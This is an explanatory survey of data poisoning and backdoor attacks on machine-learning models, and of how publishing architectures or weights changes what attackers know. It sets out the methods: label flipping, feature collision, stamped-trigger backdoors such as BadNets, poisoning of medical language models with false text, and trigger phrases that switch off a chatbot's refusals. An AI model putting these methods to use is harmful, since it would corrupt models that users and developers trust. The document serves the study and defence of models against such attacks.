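# Data poisoning and backdoors in machine-learning models, and how open architectures help attackers

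## Training, attackers and degrees of openness

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters examples in a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. An attacker can plant a backdoor this way, a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger, such as a patch of pixels or a phrase, appears in the input. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers fed misleading network traffic to a program that generated signatures for computer worms.

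Developers now train language models on text from much of the public web, where almost anyone can write, and many release the finished model for download. Whether publishing a model's design, or the model itself, makes it easier to poison or backdoor depends on what the developer published and what an attacker needs to know for a given attack.

### How a model learns

A program that sorts photographs of road signs can learn from training data, a list of examples that each pair an input $x$ (a photograph) with a label $y$ (such as "stop"). The program in this example is a neural network, made of layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a number attached, called a weight or parameter. The network's architecture is how many layers it has, how they connect and what operation each one performs. Before training, the weights are more or less random, so the program's answers are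 too.

Training needs a score for how wrong the answers are. The loss on one example, $\ell(y, x, w)$, is small when the network with weights $w$ confidently gives the right label and large when it gives a wrong one. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, write the loss on a training set $D$ of $n$ examples as a plain average:

$$L(D, w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(y_i, x_i, w)$$

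The gradient of this loss, $\nabla_w L$, gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A training step moves all the weights a little the other way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla_w L(D, w)$$

Here $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples instead of the whole set, and training repeats the step many times. Engineers choose the architecture, but the weights result from these steps. Every example in the average changes the weights slightly, and the formula has no term for who supplied it or why.

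Language models learn by the same procedure. Software cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and in pretraining the "label" for each stretch of text is the token that comes next, so no human has to label anything. The resulting model can continue a document, but it makes a poor assistant until developers train it further, in a stage called post-training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods for this stage. Supervised fine-tuning continues training on a chosen dataset, which for an assistant is typically a set of good answers to imitate. Reinforcement learning lets the model produce its own outputs and then rewards the desirable ones.

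The reward can come from human preferences or from an automatic check. For InstructGPT, an early assistant that Vassilev and colleagues use as their example, OpenAI had people compare pairs of answers, trained a reward model to predict their preferences, and then trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly. For mathematics and code, a program that checks answers can replace the reward model. Another common method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers.

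*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents the training of six language models from a university institute in Abu Dhabi. The team pretrained the largest on 15.1 trillion tokens, then trained it on 1.9 trillion more tokens of carefully selected text in a phase they call mid-training. Next they trained five copies by reinforcement learning, each on its own domain such as search or tool use, merged the copies' weights into one model, and finished with supervised fine-tuning on about 330 billion tokens. The order of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can vary; InstructGPT was fine-tuned first.

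All of these stages take in data, so *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) treats each as a possible point of attack. The stages differ in who can supply that data. Pretraining text comes largely from strangers on the internet. Fine-tuning and preference data come from smaller collections, though developers sometimes gather these from many people.

### Poisoning is not evasion

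Much of the research on attacking models concerns evasion, which newspaper accounts tend to confuse with poisoning. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained model and leaves its weights alone. Vassilev and colleagues cite an experiment in which black and white stickers on a road sign made an image classifier misread it. The classifier reads the sign correctly again once the stickers are removed. Poisoning happens during training and changes the weights, so everyone who uses the model gets the fault.

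Demontis and colleagues note that carefully optimised poison is also harder to compute than an evasion attack, because each change to the training data yields a different trained model, whereas an evasion attacker searches for a bad input against a fixed one.

Someone has to tamper with training to install a backdoor, and later put the trigger into an input to activate it. Vassilev and colleagues call backdoors the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data, although they add that an attacker who controls the training code can also use it to install one.

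With language models, poisoning can also be confused with indirect prompt injection. Suppose an attacker hides instructions on a web page. If a developer's crawler collects the page and the text ends up in a training set, that is poisoning. If a finished assistant reads the page while answering a question and follows the instructions, that is indirect prompt injection, which leaves the model's weights unchanged.

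Attackers can also tamper with the model directly. Anyone who holds a model's weights can edit them, or train them further in private, and pass the result off as the original. NIST calls this model poisoning. The victim may end up with the same kind of backdoor that poisoned data would have produced, but the attacker needs a copy of the model and a way to distribute it, rather than access to the developer's training set.

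### What the attacker wants, can do and knows

Demontis and colleagues describe an attacker by goal, capability and knowledge, and the NIST taxonomy uses the same dimensions.

An attacker may want to cause general damage. In 2008 researchers attacked a spam filter by training it on spam stuffed with words from legitimate mail, so that it began to reject legitimate mail too. Security researchers call this an availability attack, because the filter becomes useless to its owners. Vassilev and colleagues point out that such an attack is easy to detect, because the usual performance figures drop. An integrity attack aims to cause a specific error and leave the model's other behavior unchanged. It might make one particular malware file pass as harmless or, in the backdoor case, any file that carries the trigger. NIST also lists theft of private information as a goal and, for generative models,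 misuse, which means removing restrictions that the developer imposed. Poisoning can serve misuse, for instance through a backdoor phrase that switches off a chatbot's refusals.

An attacker's capability is what they can change or access. They may be able to change part of the training data, the labels, the training code, the weights or the inputs at the time of use, or they may only be able to send queries. An attacker who doesn't control the labels has fewer options. For example, someone who submits a file to a malware database cannot choose its label, because antivirus software assigns it. They are limited to a clean-label attack, in which every altered example still has the label a human would give it, so they must do all the damage through the content.

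Knowledge is the dimension on which openness bears most directly. Demontis and colleagues divide it into four parts:

- the training data;
- the feature set, meaning the form in which inputs reach the model (pixels for an image classifier; for a language model the nearest equivalent is the way software cuts text into tokens);
- the learning algorithm, including the type of model and the loss that training minimises;
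- the weights that training produced.

In this scheme, a white-box attacker knows the feature set, the training data, the type of classifier and the weights. A black-box attacker knows only the feature set and cannot query the target. This attacker has to collect similar data, train a surrogate (a stand-in for the victim's model) and hope that an attack prepared on the surrogate also works on the target.

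These terms mostly match NIST's taxonomy, with some inconsistencies. NIST allows a black-box attacker to query the model. It places a grey-box range between black-box and white-box, which includes an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, and one who has the model and its parameters but not the training data. By the second example, an attacker who downloads an ordinary open-weight model is grey-box. But in its chapter on evasion, NIST calls an attacker white-box for knowing just the architecture and parameters.

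Leaving out what the attacker knows about the training data is harmless for evasion, because the data hardly matters once the attacker has the weights. It can mislead for poisoning, which attacks the training data itself. The sensible convention is to call an attack white-box when the attacker knows the whole model (architecture and weights), grey-box when the attacker knows part of it, and black-box when the attacker knows nothing of its internals, and to state separately what the attacker knows about the data.

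### What "open" can mean

"Open" covers several different acts of publication, and they hand over different parts of that knowledge.

| The developer publishes | An outsider can | An outsider still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The architecture | Build a network of the same shape and train it on other data | The weights, and so the behaviour of the actual model |
| The weights, with the architecture | Run the model privately, compute its gradients, inspect its internal activity, train it further, pass on altered copies | The record of what shaped the weights |
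| The training code as well | See the settings and the order of the stages, and repeat the procedure on other data | The original examples |
| The training data as well | Search it for poison, retrain with parts removed, and see which sources the developer draws on | Mainly the computing power to repeat the training |

The step from the first row to the second is by far the largest for anyone who wants to attack a particular model. The complete architecture settings of all six models in *K2-Horizon* fit in a one-page table. The largest model, for example, has 61 layers, a hidden dimension of 6,144 and, in most layers, 192 specialised sub-networks, 8 of which are active for each token. Its weights fill 758 gigabytes, about two bytes for each of its 379 billion parameters. Three of the smaller models take their depth, width and attention layout from Qwen3, an earlier family from the Chinese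 company Alibaba. But they have different training data and their own weights, so nobody could use the shared dimensions to work out what one of them would reply.

Likewise, a backdoor planted through training data is in the weights, so the published description of the architecture does not show whether a model has one.

Knowing a model's architecture still helps an attacker, mainly in building a surrogate. But keeping the architecture secret protects less than it might seem to, because developers borrow so heavily from one another that an attacker who guessed a new model was a transformer much like the previous one would often be roughly right.

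Most of what people call open-source AI belongs in the second row. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download. It notes that such releases usually leave out the training pipeline and the datasets, and that nobody can reproduce the training from start to finish without them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and found that the share going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

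Some releases are more complete. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) comes with all of its training datasets, including the preference pairs. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) comes with checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from every major training stage. Outsiders can use these checkpoints to look for the stage at which a behaviour first appeared.

Closed models also vary in how much access they give outsiders. Bengio and colleagues describe a scale from models no outsider can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to services that let customers fine-tune a model they cannot download. A fine-tuning service trains on data that customers supply, so a malicious customer, or a careless one with a contaminated dataset, can change the behaviour of a customised copy without access to the weights.

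Developers normally release open weights after training has ended, too late to help anyone poison that training run. The weights can still help an attacker target a company that fine-tunes the model on its own data, a successor trained on similar sources, or users who download a doctored copy from somewhere else. This exposure is permanent because, as Tse and colleagues stress, developers cannot withdraw an open model, although they can release a closed one later.

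### How researchers measure an attack

The attack success rate is the share of triggered or targeted test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Suppose a backdoor is meant to make a model read any sign with a certain sticker as "speed limit". A tester adds the sticker to 1,000 photographs of other signs, and if the model answers "speed limit" for 970 of them, the rate is 97%. The photographs should exclude real speed-limit signs, which would count as successes even if the backdoor had no effect. The rate also means little unless the same test is run on an unpoisoned model for comparison. When the target is a single photograph, a trained model gives only a hit or a miss, so experimenters repeat the whole attack with many targets and report the share of hits.

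Clean accuracy is the model's performance on ordinary inputs without a trigger. For language models, scores on standard benchmarks usually serve as a proxy. An availability attack succeeds by lowering clean accuracy, while a backdoor attacker wants to leave it unchanged because a drop would reveal the attack. A high attack success rate is therefore little evidence of stealth without the clean accuracy.

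The number of poisoned examples is easy to confuse with the poisoning rate, which is those examples' share of the training data. One thousand poisoned photographs make up 2% of a set of 50,000 and 0.002% of a set of 50 million. For text, the rate also depends on whether it is measured in documents or tokens, because documents vary widely in length.

At the scale of a modern language model, many poisoned documents can still be a tiny share of the training data. A thousand documents of 1,000 tokens each total a million tokens, or about 0.0000066% of the 15.1 trillion pretraining tokens of the largest K2-Horizon model. The rate would be about 46 times higher if the same documents were among its 330 billion fine-tuning tokens. To reach even 0.1% of the pretraining data, an attacker would need about 15 million such documents. Size therefore protects a large training set fairly well against attacks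 that depend on the poisoning rate, but hardly at all against those that depend on the number of poisoned documents.

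## How poisoned examples change what a model learns

Poisoning can work without a trigger. An attacker who adds the right training examples can lower a model's overall accuracy, or make it wrong about one photograph or one fact, without altering the inputs users later give it.

### A boundary that moves

Suppose a program sorts numbers into two classes. It has ten training examples of each, with a mean of 0 for the first class and 10 for the second. It assigns a new number to the class whose mean is nearer, so the boundary is at the midpoint, 5, and an input of 6 falls in the second class.

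An attacker now adds two examples at 20, both labelled as the first class. The mean of that class becomes

$$\frac{10 \times 0 + 2 \times 20}{12} \approx 3.33$$

and the boundary moves to $(3.33 + 10)/2 \approx 6.67$. The input at 6 now falls in the first class.

With 100 clean examples per class, the same two points move the first mean only to 0.39 and the boundary to about 5.2, so the input at 6 is safe. The poisoned share decides the outcome here. To capture the input, the attacker has to push the first mean past 2, which takes more than one point at 20 for every nine clean examples in the class. That means 2 points against 10 clean examples, or 12 against 100. (Some backdoors don't follow this rule, and about 250 documents have been enough to plant one in language models of very different sizes.)

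The attacker could also move the points further out. Two examples at 110 would capture the input even against 100 clean ones, because a single example can shift a mean by any amount. But anyone who plotted the data would notice them. Attacks on real models involve the same trade-off between strength and plausibility.

### The two-level problem

In general, the attacker has to choose data so that the model which minimises training loss on it also serves the attacker's aim. Let $D$ be the clean training data, $P$ the poison, and $V$ a set of ordinary examples on which the attacker measures the damage. An attacker who wants to lower accuracy has to solve

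$$\max_{P} \; L(V, w^*(P)) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(P) \in \arg\min_{w} \; L(D \cup P, w)$$

The right-hand part is ordinary training on the mixed data. In the left-hand part, the attacker chooses $P$ to make the resulting weights do badly on $V$. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, treat this as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which one player moves first and the other responds.

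When the attacker only wants the model to give a single input $x_t$ the wrong label $y_p$, only the left-hand part changes, becoming $\min_P \ell(y_p, x_t, w^*(P))$. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this version.

The poison affects the attacker's score only through the trained weights. To improve a poisoned example step by step, the attacker needs to know how the finished weights would shift if that example changed slightly:

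$$\frac{\partial L(V, w^*)}{\partial P} = \frac{\partial L(V, w^*)}{\partial w^*} \, \frac{\partial w^*}{\partial P}$$

The last factor makes an exact solution infeasible for deep networks. For some simple models, which have a single best set of weights, calculus gives the factor exactly. Training a deep network can end at many different sets of weights, depending on the random starting weights and the order of the batches. Even when the final weights are known, the exact formula involves inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, which has a trillion entries for a network of only a million weights. The attacker would also have to retrain the network after every change to the poison.

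Practical attacks on neural networks therefore approximate training. Some simulate only a few training steps, and others assume that most of the network's layers stay fixed. Gradient matching holds the whole model fixed and looks for poisoned examples that would push the weights in the direction the attacker wants.

### Spam filters, false labels and support vector machines

The earliest targets were simple enough that attackers could predict the effect of their poison. The 2008 attack on a spam filter used spam filled with words from legitimate mail. Suppose a filter has learned from 1,000 legitimate messages and 1,000 spam messages. The word "invoice" appears in 50 of the legitimate messages and 1 of the spam messages, so the filter treats it as strong evidence that a message is legitimate. An attacker then sends 100 spam messages containing the word. Once the filter has learned from these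 too, the word appears in 101 of 1,100 spam messages, or about 9%, against 5% of the legitimate ones. It is now mild evidence of spam. If the attacker does this with enough everyday words, the filter starts to reject ordinary mail.

All the labels in this attack are correct, since the messages really are spam, and the attacker only has to send email. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes a narrower version, in which a retailer wants an organisation's spam filter to block a competitor's messages and adds to the filter's training data by emailing people inside the organisation.

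An attacker who controls labels can mislabel some examples without changing the examples themselves, which is called label flipping. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning research, mentions a real case in which extremists tagged pictures of wheeled portable ovens as Jewish baby strollers to corrupt Google's image search. Carefully chosen flips do more harm than random ones. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), Xiao and Eckert devised an algorithm that searches for the flips that maximise a support vector machine's error.

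A support vector machine separates two classes with the widest margin it can find. Only the examples on or inside the margin, or on the wrong side of the boundary, determine where the boundary lies, so a single well-placed example can shift it. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, developed a method for placing such an example. They assumed the attacker knows the learning algorithm and the training data, which they admitted is generally unrealistic, although an attacker could collect similar data instead.

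Their method starts with a copy of an ordinary example and flips its label. It retrains the machine with this point included, computes the direction that would raise the loss on held-out examples fastest, and moves the point slightly that way. It repeats these steps until the loss stops rising. For this kind of model, the missing factor in the chain rule has an exact formula, so each step takes little computation. With a linear boundary, the loss can keep rising as the point moves further away, as with the mean in the midpoint example, so the researchers had to limit how far it could move.

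"Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines" tests its attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 against 1, with 100 training images. In the runs shown, one crafted image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run began with an image whose label had been flipped, and that change alone raised the error rate much less. The crafted images were blurred mixtures of the two digits. For instance, the foot of a 7 straightened to look more like a 1.

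One image in about a hundred is a large share for a single example, and the results varied a lot between random samples. When Lu and colleagues later ran this attack with the poison held at 3% of the clean data, it became less effective as the training set grew. Real attacks can therefore scale worse than the midpoint example, in which a constant share of poison has a constant effect.

### General damage to neural networks

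For years, attempts to lower a neural network's overall accuracy had very little effect. Lu and colleagues tested several existing methods on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), with one poisoned image for every 33 clean ones. Flipping labels barely affected the networks. Even with as many flipped examples as clean ones, accuracy on the digits fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points. One earlier optimisation method, which had worked on a set of 1,000 images, needed 2,153 hours of computing to lower a small network's accuracy by 0.09 points on the full collection.

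Their own attack trains a second network to generate the poison. The victim's stand-in takes 20 training steps on the mix of clean and poisoned data, then the generator takes one step that accounts for how the victim's weights would respond, and the cycle repeats. The generator's step uses an approximation to avoid building the huge matrix. The labels stay correct. On CIFAR-10, the attack added about 1,050 poisoned images to 35,000 clean ones and lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, a widely used image network, from 94.95% to 89.41%. Preparing the poison took 162 hours on eight graphics processors.

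The same team raised these figures the following year. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, first damaged a network's weights directly and then looked for data that would lead training to the damaged weights. Training can settle only where the gradient is zero. The poison therefore has to cancel the pull of the clean data at the chosen weights $w$:

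$$\nabla_w L(D, w) + \varepsilon \, \nabla_w L(P, w) = 0$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. The table gives the accuracy loss, in percentage points, when $\varepsilon$ is 3%.

| Model and images | Clean accuracy | Flipped labels | 2022 attack | 2023 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.79 | about 23 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 98.04% | 0.05 | 1.50 | 6.10 |
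| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 0.01 | 1.11 | 9.55 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 0.16 | 5.54 | 13.73 |

The cancellation equation also shows why some damage is out of reach. Logistic regression, the simplest model in the table, is a linear classifier whose loss flattens out for examples it already gets right. In its two-class form, multiplying a single example's gradient by the weights, $w \cdot \nabla_w \ell$, never gives less than about −0.28, however extreme the example. If the clean data give a positive value $c$ for the same product, the poison can offset it only when

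$$\varepsilon \geq \frac{c}{0.28}$$

Below that threshold, no poison can make training settle at those weights. A model that minimises squared error has no such threshold, so in principle an arbitrarily small share of poison is enough. A class mean is the simplest such model, which is why two sufficiently distant points could always defeat the midpoint classifier.

For deep networks, a similar threshold is necessary but not sufficient. Editing ResNet-18's weights directly lowered its accuracy by 21.69 points. Lu and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need 129 poisoned images for every 100 clean ones to reach the same weights through data, and at that ratio their poison lowered accuracy by 19.98 points. An attacker who can edit the weights can therefore do this damage far more easily than one who can only supply examples.

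Part of the 2023 attack's strength also came from unnatural pixel values. When the team limited the poison for the small convolutional network to the range found in clean images, the accuracy loss fell from 9.55 points to 5.87. Sever, a filter that removes examples with outlying gradients, reduced it further to 4.36. Both attacks are designed for an attacker who has the developer's training data and knows the model and the training procedure. Such an attacker can do real harm to a small image classifier, but a developer would easily notice a drop in accuracy from 95% to 81%.

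### An error on one chosen input

An attacker who needs the model to make only one mistake has a much better chance. If they control the labels, they can add the input they want misclassified to the training set with the wrong label, and a network that fits its training data closely will repeat the error. Shafahi and colleagues showed how to cause the same mistake when someone honest labels the data.

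Their method, feature collision, exploits how image networks are built. The earlier layers turn a picture's pixels into a list of numbers, called features, that describe what is in the picture. The last layer draws a boundary between classes in the space of those features. Two pictures that look different to a person can have nearly the same features. Suppose the attacker wants a particular photograph of a fish to pass as a dog.

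1. The attacker picks the fish photograph $t$ as the target and any photograph of a dog $b$ as the base.
2. Starting from the dog, they search for an image $p$ whose features $f(p)$ are close to those of the fish and whose pixels are close to those of the dog:

$$p = \arg\min_{x} \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta \, \|x - b\|^2$$

3. The number $\beta$ sets how closely the result has to resemble the dog. With a suitable value, a human labeller sees an ordinary dog and labels it "dog".
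4. The developer trains on a dataset that includes this image. Its features lie among those of fish, so the boundary has to turn to bring it onto the dog side.
5. The target fish has almost the same features as the poison and ends up on the dog side with it. The target photograph was never in the training set, so training does nothing to correct the error.

Shafahi and colleagues first tested this on transfer learning, in which a developer takes a published network, freezes its earlier layers and trains only the last one on their own small dataset. They used the image network InceptionV3, with 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish. Each attack needed only one poisoned image, about 0.06% of the training set. The attack succeeded on all 1,099 targets they tried, and accuracy on other photographs fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. The poisoned image rotated the network's decision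 boundary by an average of 23 degrees.

The perfect score is partly due to the set-up, as the researchers acknowledge. The last layer had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 examples, so it could fit every one of them, including the poison. The attack also depends on knowing the features, so the attacker needed the weights of the underlying network, though not the developer's training data. Anyone can download those weights when the developer builds on a published model.

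Feature collision works much less well when the developer trains all the layers. The early layers then adjust until the poisoned dog has dog-like features again, the boundary hardly moves, and the model still classifies the fish correctly. To prevent this, the researchers blended a copy of the target into each poisoned image at up to 30% opacity, and used many different base images so that the network could not easily separate all of them from the target. With 50 poisoned images, they made a small CIFAR-10 network mistake a chosen bird for a dog in about 60% of trials. When they tried to make the network mistake an aeroplane for a frog, the success rate was 53% on random targets and 70% on the aeroplanes it had classified least confidently.

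How often an attack succeeds depends heavily on the choice of target. Xu and colleagues tested a newer attack, gradient matching, on ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. They poisoned 1% of the training images and assumed the attacker knew the data and the architecture. They took 100 photographs of aeroplanes and tried to make the model misclassify each one as each of the nine other classes. The average success rate was 78.94%, but it varied widely between combinations of photograph and class. About 59% of the combinations succeeded in every trial, and about 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials.

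The researchers could partly predict which targets would resist poisoning by training 100 clean networks and recording, after each pass through the data, whether the network classified a photograph correctly. Poisoning succeeded 47.28% of the time on aeroplanes that the networks got right almost throughout training, compared with 93.83% on those they often got wrong. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because it includes photographs that the clean networks already misclassified. Across all ten classes, a clean model already gave the attacker's desired answer in about one in eight of the combinations.

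The gap between the two groups widened with less poison. At 1% poison, photographs of dogs were easy targets whichever group they came from, but at 0.1% the attack succeeded on 26% of the consistently recognised photographs and 66% of the others. The pattern did not hold on a harder dataset with 200 classes and only 500 training images in each. Still, a developer worried about one particular input should not rely on an average success rate over random targets.

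### False facts in language models

A language model learns what people tend to write about a subject, so one-sided training text can skew its answers even if nobody intends it. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) describes a developer who trains a model on news articles that mostly take one political side on an issue. Even if the articles contain nothing false, the imbalance is enough to make the model favour that side.

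Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues tested deliberate data poisoning in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US government patient-safety site, describes a simulated attack in which the researchers put false medical information into a popular training dataset. The dataset, The Pile, includes reputable medical text from sources such as PubMed. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the team used AI to write 150,000 misleading medical articles within 24 hours.

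TechSpot reports that in one set of experiments, researchers replaced 0.5% or 1% of the training material on one of three medical topics with poisoned text. The resulting models gave more misinformation on that topic and more harmful answers on medical subjects that the poisoned text did not cover.

The researchers then reduced the amount of poisoned text. At the lowest level, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation from 2,000 articles. Futurism reports that harmful content increased by 4.8% as a result, a modest effect but a notable one for so little text. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the model's answers at this level contained incorrect information. The 4.8% increase is a better measure of the poison's effect, because the 7% figure includes mistakes an unpoisoned model would also make.

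The most popular open-source benchmarks for medical language models could not detect the poisoned ones, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the work took place. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes from this that developers should not use benchmark scores as their main safety signal. In a simulation, the researchers caught 91.9% of the harmful content with a program that compared a model's statements with a database of established medical relationships.

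An attacker can also plant a false fact by changing a model's weights. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports an experiment in which researchers altered 1.1% of a model's weights and used no poisoned text. They tested the method on 1,025 false biomedical statements, and the model kept its performance on other biomedical tasks.

Planting a false fact differs from planting a conditional behaviour mainly because the poison has to counteract accurate training text on the same questions. Every accurate article about vaccines pushes the weights towards the accurate answer, and the poison pushes them the other way. Its effect therefore probably depends on its share of the text about the topic, which can be far larger than its share of the whole training set. If vaccines took up one token in 10,000, poison amounting to 0.001% of all tokens would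 be a tenth of the training text about them. If the model learns the false fact, anyone who asks an ordinary question about it may get the wrong answer, including a tester.

A model with a conditional behaviour might answer questions about vaccines correctly unless the message contains a certain rare phrase. Clean text almost never contains the phrase, so little of the training data counteracts the poison, and the model can learn to answer falsely when the phrase appears and correctly otherwise. Testers who question the model before release would get correct answers unless they happened to include the phrase. A program that checks each answer as the model gives it could still catch a false one when someone uses the phrase.

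## How a backdoor is installed and how it differs from other poisoning

An attacker can install a backdoor by copying some training examples, adding a trigger to the copies and pairing each copy with the output the attacker wants. Ordinary training then links the trigger to that output. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that this works on image classifiers, and researchers have since adapted the method to face recognition and language models.

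### Stamped images

Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays an outside company to train a network. The customer chooses the architecture and accepts the weights if the network does well on private test images. A dishonest trainer who could choose the architecture might combine one network that gives correct answers, another that gives the attacker's answers, and a third that detects the trigger and switches between the other two. But the customer would notice the extra networks, so the trainer has to produce the same behaviour with the customer's architecture.

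The researchers first tried this with handwritten digits. Their trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in a corner that is dark in every clean image. They copied randomly chosen training images, added the trigger, changed the labels and retrained the network. In one version, they trained the network to read every triggered digit as the next digit up. It did so for more than 99% of triggered test images, and its error rate on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained only on clean images. Some filters in the network's first layer appeared to respond specifically to the trigger, so training had produced something like the third network by itself.

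This attacker had advantages over an outsider who only contributes data. The researchers poisoned a large share of the training set (they call 10% low), and in some runs they had to change the learning rate or batch size to get training to converge.

The researchers then trained a road-sign detector on 8,612 images. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a sticky note. They added it digitally to images of stop signs and relabelled these as speed-limit signs. Depending on the trigger, the detector misread 90.3% to 94.2% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. It also misread a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it, with 95% confidence.

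The backdoored detector's average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for one without a backdoor. But when the backdoor used the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer who checked the accuracy for each class might have noticed a problem, but not its cause.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a much weaker attacker, who doesn't know the architecture, weights or training data. This attacker can influence training only by adding a few images to a face-recognition system's training set. The system in their main experiments learned from a collection of about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, and an unpoisoned version identified 97.83% of clean test images correctly.

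| Trigger | Poisoned images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One person's photograph, with slight noise | 5 | 100% |
| Purple sunglasses added to any face | 57 | about 90% |
| Random pattern mixed into the whole image | 115 | 97.43% |
| Large black-framed glasses, faint in training and solid in use | 57 | 7.25% |

Clean accuracy stayed between 97.5% and 98% in all of these cases. Other glasses did not activate the backdoor.

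To mix in a pattern $k$, the attacker replaces an image $x$ with $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$. The weight $\alpha$ can differ between training and use. With the random pattern, Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 in the poisoned training images, where people would hardly notice the pattern, and to 0.5 in the images meant to activate the backdoor. When they used 0.1 in the latter, the attack succeeded only 1.83% of the time.

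Five volunteers also tested the attack by wearing real sunglasses. The poisoned images used in each volunteer's test included no photographs of that volunteer. With 40 poisoned images, the attack worked from every camera angle for two volunteers. For the other three, it still failed from some angles even with 200.

The attacker gave all 57 images with sunglasses the same person's label. These images are less than 0.01% of the collection, but they would make up roughly a tenth of the images with that label if the person had the average number of photographs, about 470.

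Neither the *BadNets* attack nor the one by Chen and colleagues depends on the network's design. The trainer in *BadNets* knew the architecture because the customer had specified it, but would have stamped and relabelled images in the same way for any other architecture. Chen and colleagues succeeded without knowing the architecture.

### Why one model can learn both behaviours

Let $T(x)$ be an input $x$ with the trigger added, $y_a$ the attacker's label, $D$ the clean training set, $P$ the set of inputs the attacker stamps, and $\rho$ the poisoning rate. The average loss over the mixed training set is then

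$$L(w) = (1-\rho)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell(y, x, w) \;+\; \rho\,\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\ell(y_a, T(x), w)$$

The training loss for a backdoored model is the sum of two parts. The first is low when the model handles clean inputs correctly, and the second is low when it gives the attacker's answer to triggered inputs. The attacker doesn't need to change the loss function, because averaging the loss over a training set that contains both kinds of example produces this sum.

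Both parts can be low at once because they concern different inputs. The model has to answer "stop" for a plain stop sign and "speed limit" for one with a sticker. Manoj and Blum (2021) describe this as "learning two classifiers in one" in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. It requires spare capacity, which means the model can give arbitrary labels to some inputs that never occur in clean data while still labelling ordinary inputs correctly. They prove that some simple learning problems have no spare capacity, so a backdoor cannot succeed there.

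A classifier with a separate weight for the trigger makes the mechanism easy to follow. It scores an input as

$$s = w \cdot x + v z$$

where $z$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. A positive score means the class the attacker wants. The gradient of the loss with respect to $v$ always contains the factor $z$, so it is exactly zero for every clean example. For a triggered example with the attacker's label, the logistic loss is $\ln(1+e^{-s})$, and a gradient step of size 1 raises $v$ by $1/(1+e^{s})$.

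Take an input with a clean score of −4, hold $w$ fixed and start with $v = 0$. Training on five triggered copies gives:

| Triggered copy | Score before the step | Increase in $v$ | $v$ after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | −3.02 | 0.95 | 1.94 |
| 3 | −2.06 | 0.89 | 2.82 |
| 4 | −1.18 | 0.76 | 3.59 |
| 5 | −0.41 | 0.60 | 4.19 |

The triggered input now scores −4 + 4.19 = 0.19, so the classifier gives the attacker's answer. Without the trigger, the same input still scores −4. Adding a million clean examples between the copies would make no difference, because none of them would change $v$. In the midpoint classifier, by contrast, every clean example helped keep the class mean in place.

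Manoj and Blum prove a more general version of this. If the clean data leave some of a model's features unused, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs does not grow with the number of clean ones. The attacker may not need to know which features are unused, because a random direction usually works in a model with enough spare dimensions.

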